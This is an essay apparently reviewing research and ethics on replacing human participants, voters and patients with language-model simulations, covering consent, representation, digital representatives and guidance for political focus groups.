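Agnew and colleagues also raise an objection that they think no technical progress could answer. When a person testing two websites presses 2 on a seven-point scale, the researcher infers a preference partly by imagining being in that person's place. The researcher would have no such basis if an alien pressed the same button. This is a good reason not to treat a model's answer as a report of an experience, but a weaker reason not to use it as a prediction, since people can rely on a predictive instrument such as a barometer without imagining themselves in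 its place.

### Does a poll measure opinion or forecast an outcome?

Whether a simulation can replace a poll depends partly on what the poll is for. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes forecasts of future events from measurements of something that exists now. An election forecast predicts a count of ballots, and some experts make one without interviewing voters, using economic growth and the president's approval. The share of voters who would choose a candidate today is much harder to determine, because no later event reveals it.

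A simulated poll can therefore be a respectable forecast, but if it is used as a measurement, only people's own answers could show whether it is right. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an opinion piece in a campaign trade magazine, describes a hypothetical manager who asks a model what undecided voters think after a debate and gets an answer that may be correct but that no voter gave.

The distinction isn't completely sharp. Recht notes that pollsters can't collect truly random samples, so they already use predictive models to adjust their results. But their models at least start from what some people said about the question.

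Polls also affect politics. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, says that leaders might learn about public opinion from AI and then reflect an artificial version of it back to the public. Answering a poll gives people a small say in what leaders hear, which they would lose even if the simulator were perfectly accurate.

### Who has a claim to be asked?

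Agnew and colleagues reviewed 16 proposals for replacing participants, from 13 papers and three commercial products. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale, eight mentioned cost, eight mentioned more diverse data, and six mentioned protecting participants from harm.

Their main objection is that replacement conflicts with representation and inclusion. They define representation as making people's interests present in a process and responding to them, and inclusion as giving people some power over it. A perfect simulator could provide much of the representation if its owners kept it up to date and acted on its answers, but it could not provide inclusion. Real participants can withhold their data, leave, complain, or report an unethical study to the press. A program could produce the same complaint, but its owner could delete it, leaving nobody to pursue the matter.

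The strength of people's claim to be consulted depends on what is at stake for them. Someone paid to label photographs of trucks has no special right to be consulted about trucks, although they may lose income if a model replaces them. Residents have a much stronger claim when the city redesigns their street, as do disabled people when a company designs a device for them.

Anthis and colleagues reply that they have seen nobody in the research literature propose replacing participants entirely. Some companies come closer to proposing this. Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) point out in *'Simulacrum of Stories'* that the startup Synthetic Users advertised user research "without the users" in 2023. Partial replacement can also exclude a group completely if researchers interview the people who are easy to reach and simulate the rest.

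### What interviewers found

Kapania and colleagues asked 19 qualitative researchers, most of them academics, to repeat interviews from their own studies with GPT-4 Turbo playing the participant. Each researcher brought a transcript of a real interview for comparison. Most were skeptical at first, then surprised by how familiar the answers sounded. Simulated answers about senior care homes, for instance, mentioned residents' lack of control over their routines, as real residents had.

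The differences became clearer as the interviews went on. One researcher recalled an occupational therapist who first described best practice and admitted only on the fourth day that staff often separated people with dementia from other residents. The researcher expected a model to give only the official answer. Another found that a simulated worker mixed employees' views with benefits that managers like to claim. A third had assumed that ride-sharing apps gave drivers too little information. Some real drivers had disagreed, but the model's answers tended to agree with whatever a question assumed.

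These are failures of accuracy, and the study used short persona prompts and a model that is now old. The objections about consent would apply to any model, however accurate. One researcher asked a gig worker about a sensitive subject and could tell that he knew more than he wanted to say. A perfect simulation of him would also leave out what he kept back, but a researcher could rerun it with different questions until its output revealed the answer.

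### People nobody asks

Defenders of simulation can reply that the alternative is often no consultation. A small charity that cannot interview refugees in six languages might use a simulation to find needs it had overlooked. If the simulator were perfect, the refugees would be better off with it than with nothing, though they would still have no power over the charity's plans.

Current models are a much less reliable substitute, because they tend to flatten or misrepresent the groups that surveys also miss. A researcher in Kapania and colleagues' study realized that recruiting through social media had left out people who were rarely online, and a model's training text has a similar gap. The charity could sensibly use a simulation to prepare its questions, but it should then find at least a few refugees to answer them.

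Simulation can also spare people harm. Agnew and colleagues accept that a researcher might tolerate some inaccuracy to protect participants from risk. One of the interviewers suggested simulating members of hate groups, whom she did not feel safe meeting. This argument is weaker when other people will depend on the results. A simulation that is wrong about what to say to a suicidal person could hurt the people the research was meant to help.

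Researchers shouldn't assume that people want to be spared from taking part. Students who had struggled with remote learning during the pandemic welcomed an interview as a chance to describe their frustrations. Agnew and colleagues recommend asking people whether they want to give up their role.

### Consent to being simulated

The participants in the Stanford digital twin study agreed to be simulated, but anyone can use public material to simulate a person without asking them. 404 Media describes a study in which language models, given Wikipedia biographies, impersonated real speakers from the British debate program *Question Time* and answered audience questions. A representative sample of 948 people in the UK rated the models' answers as more authentic than the speakers' real ones. People may therefore believe a simulation of someone even when it gets that person's views wrong.

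A perfect simulator could reveal opinions that a person has chosen to keep private, and someone who agrees to one interview hasn't agreed to answer every later question. Consent should therefore specify which subjects a digital twin may answer questions about, who may question it, and when its owner will delete it.

### Models that speak for someone

Consent matters even more when a model's answer counts toward a decision. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models to stand in for members of a group. In their test case, three to five people in the UK each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. A mediator model drafts a consensus statement, each person criticizes the draft, and the mediator revises it. A digital representative writes the opinion or criticism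 for an absent person. Jarrett and colleagues conclude that training models to do this is feasible.

They don't require a representative to use the person's own words. It succeeds if the group does equally well with it as with the person:

E[*Q*(*ω*) | person takes part] = E[*Q*(*ω*) | representative takes part]

Here *ω* is the group's final decision and *Q* is its value to the members. The two sides should be equal for every decision procedure and every way of valuing outcomes under consideration.

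This definition sensibly excludes differences in style, but it can also exclude a dissenter's views. Suppose four members of a group support a plan and one opposes it. Under majority rule, the opponent's representative could vote yes without changing the result. The error would show up only if the test included another procedure, such as a unanimity rule. A dissenter may also want the objection on record even if it won't change the result.

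Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model's predictions to summarize the views of a large group. An ordinary vote offers a fixed list of options, but their method can generate new ones. People first describe their opinions in their own words. The model then predicts how highly each person would rate a given statement, and writes statements that particular groups would rate highly. The method selects a small set of statements and assigns each person to one.

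If the model does both tasks perfectly, the result satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. With 100 people and five statements, each statement has 20 people assigned to it. The condition rules out, for example, a case where 20 people would all give some other statement at least 4 points but would each give their assigned statement fewer than 4. The process therefore can't ignore a fifth of the population that agrees on something. But if the model misjudges what those people want, the process may appear to meet the condition and still ignore them.

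In a trial on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues turned the opinions of 100 Americans into five statements, then recruited another 100 people to judge them. In this second group, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well". This is good evidence because real people made the final judgment. Asking the original participants as well would let them correct statements written on their behalf.

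A patient who has lost consciousness can't take part. Doctors usually ask relatives what the patient would have wanted, but a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues found that such surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly only 68% of the time. In 2024 Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on a patient's own writing and past decisions to help predict their choices. The case for a perfect simulator is strongest here, since the aim is to follow the patient's wishes and nobody can ask the patient. Some patients would still rather have a spouse decide, even if the spouse might guess wrong.

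*Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (2026) objects to calling such tools digital twins because the name encourages misplaced trust. Misplaced trust is a serious concern in a hospital, where a wrong prediction could lead to an irreversible decision.

We suggest the following forms of consent and correction for the three uses.

| Use | Consent | Correction |
|---|---|---|
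| Representative in a group decision | The person chooses which decisions it may join and can withdraw it at any time | The person can change what it submits before the decision becomes final |
| Summary of a group's opinions | Participants know that a model will predict their views on new statements | Participants rate the final statements, and organizers revise any that a group rejects |
| Prediction of a patient's wishes | The patient agrees in advance and says how much weight relatives should have | The patient checks sample predictions while well, and relatives and doctors can challenge later ones |

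### Rules and professional practice

American research rules define a human subject as a living person from whom a researcher gets information through interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. A study that questions only invented personas would usually have no human subjects under this definition, even if its conclusions affected a real group. If a researcher interviewed someone to build a digital twin, the person interviewed would be a human subject.

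The main international code for market research, which the International Chamber of Commerce and the industry body ESOMAR revised in 2025, calls for transparency about AI and synthetic data. Some companies state the limits of their own simulations. The polling company Ipsos says in *Marginal Moments*, which covers a British general election, that its AI personas can't fully replicate human decisions and are most useful for early creative work. After reading statements from local candidates, four out of five personas preferred a candidate from a party they hadn't previously favored. Real voters probably wouldn't switch so easily.

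*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed guidance on when political parties can use simulated focus groups, based on the purpose of the group and how serious a mistake would be.

| Purpose | Internal brainstorming | Limited, reversible decisions | High-stakes decisions, such as paid advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing messages or testing scenarios | Invented personas or personas based on voter data | Personas based on voter data, with checks by real people | Simulations checked by real people can suggest what to test, but live groups or experiments must support the final choice |
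| Learning how voters form and defend their views | Human group | Human group | Human group |

They require human groups for the second purpose because participants influence one another through interruptions, silences and social pressure, which current simulations don't reproduce reliably. AI can still help plan such a group or analyze what people said.

Novelli and colleagues also worry that a faction in a political party could rerun a simulation until it got the result it wanted. Staff who rarely listen to real voters may also lose the skill of interpreting them, which a party can't quickly rebuild during a crisis. When a group mixes people with AI participants, the people should know this beforehand, and a party should never present simulated answers as public opinion.

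They would ban three uses: simulating another party's voters to design attacks on it, finding messages that discourage targeted groups from voting, and refining disinformation. Greater accuracy would make these uses more dangerous, because a party that could predict exactly how each voter would react could work out what would keep its opponents' supporters at home.
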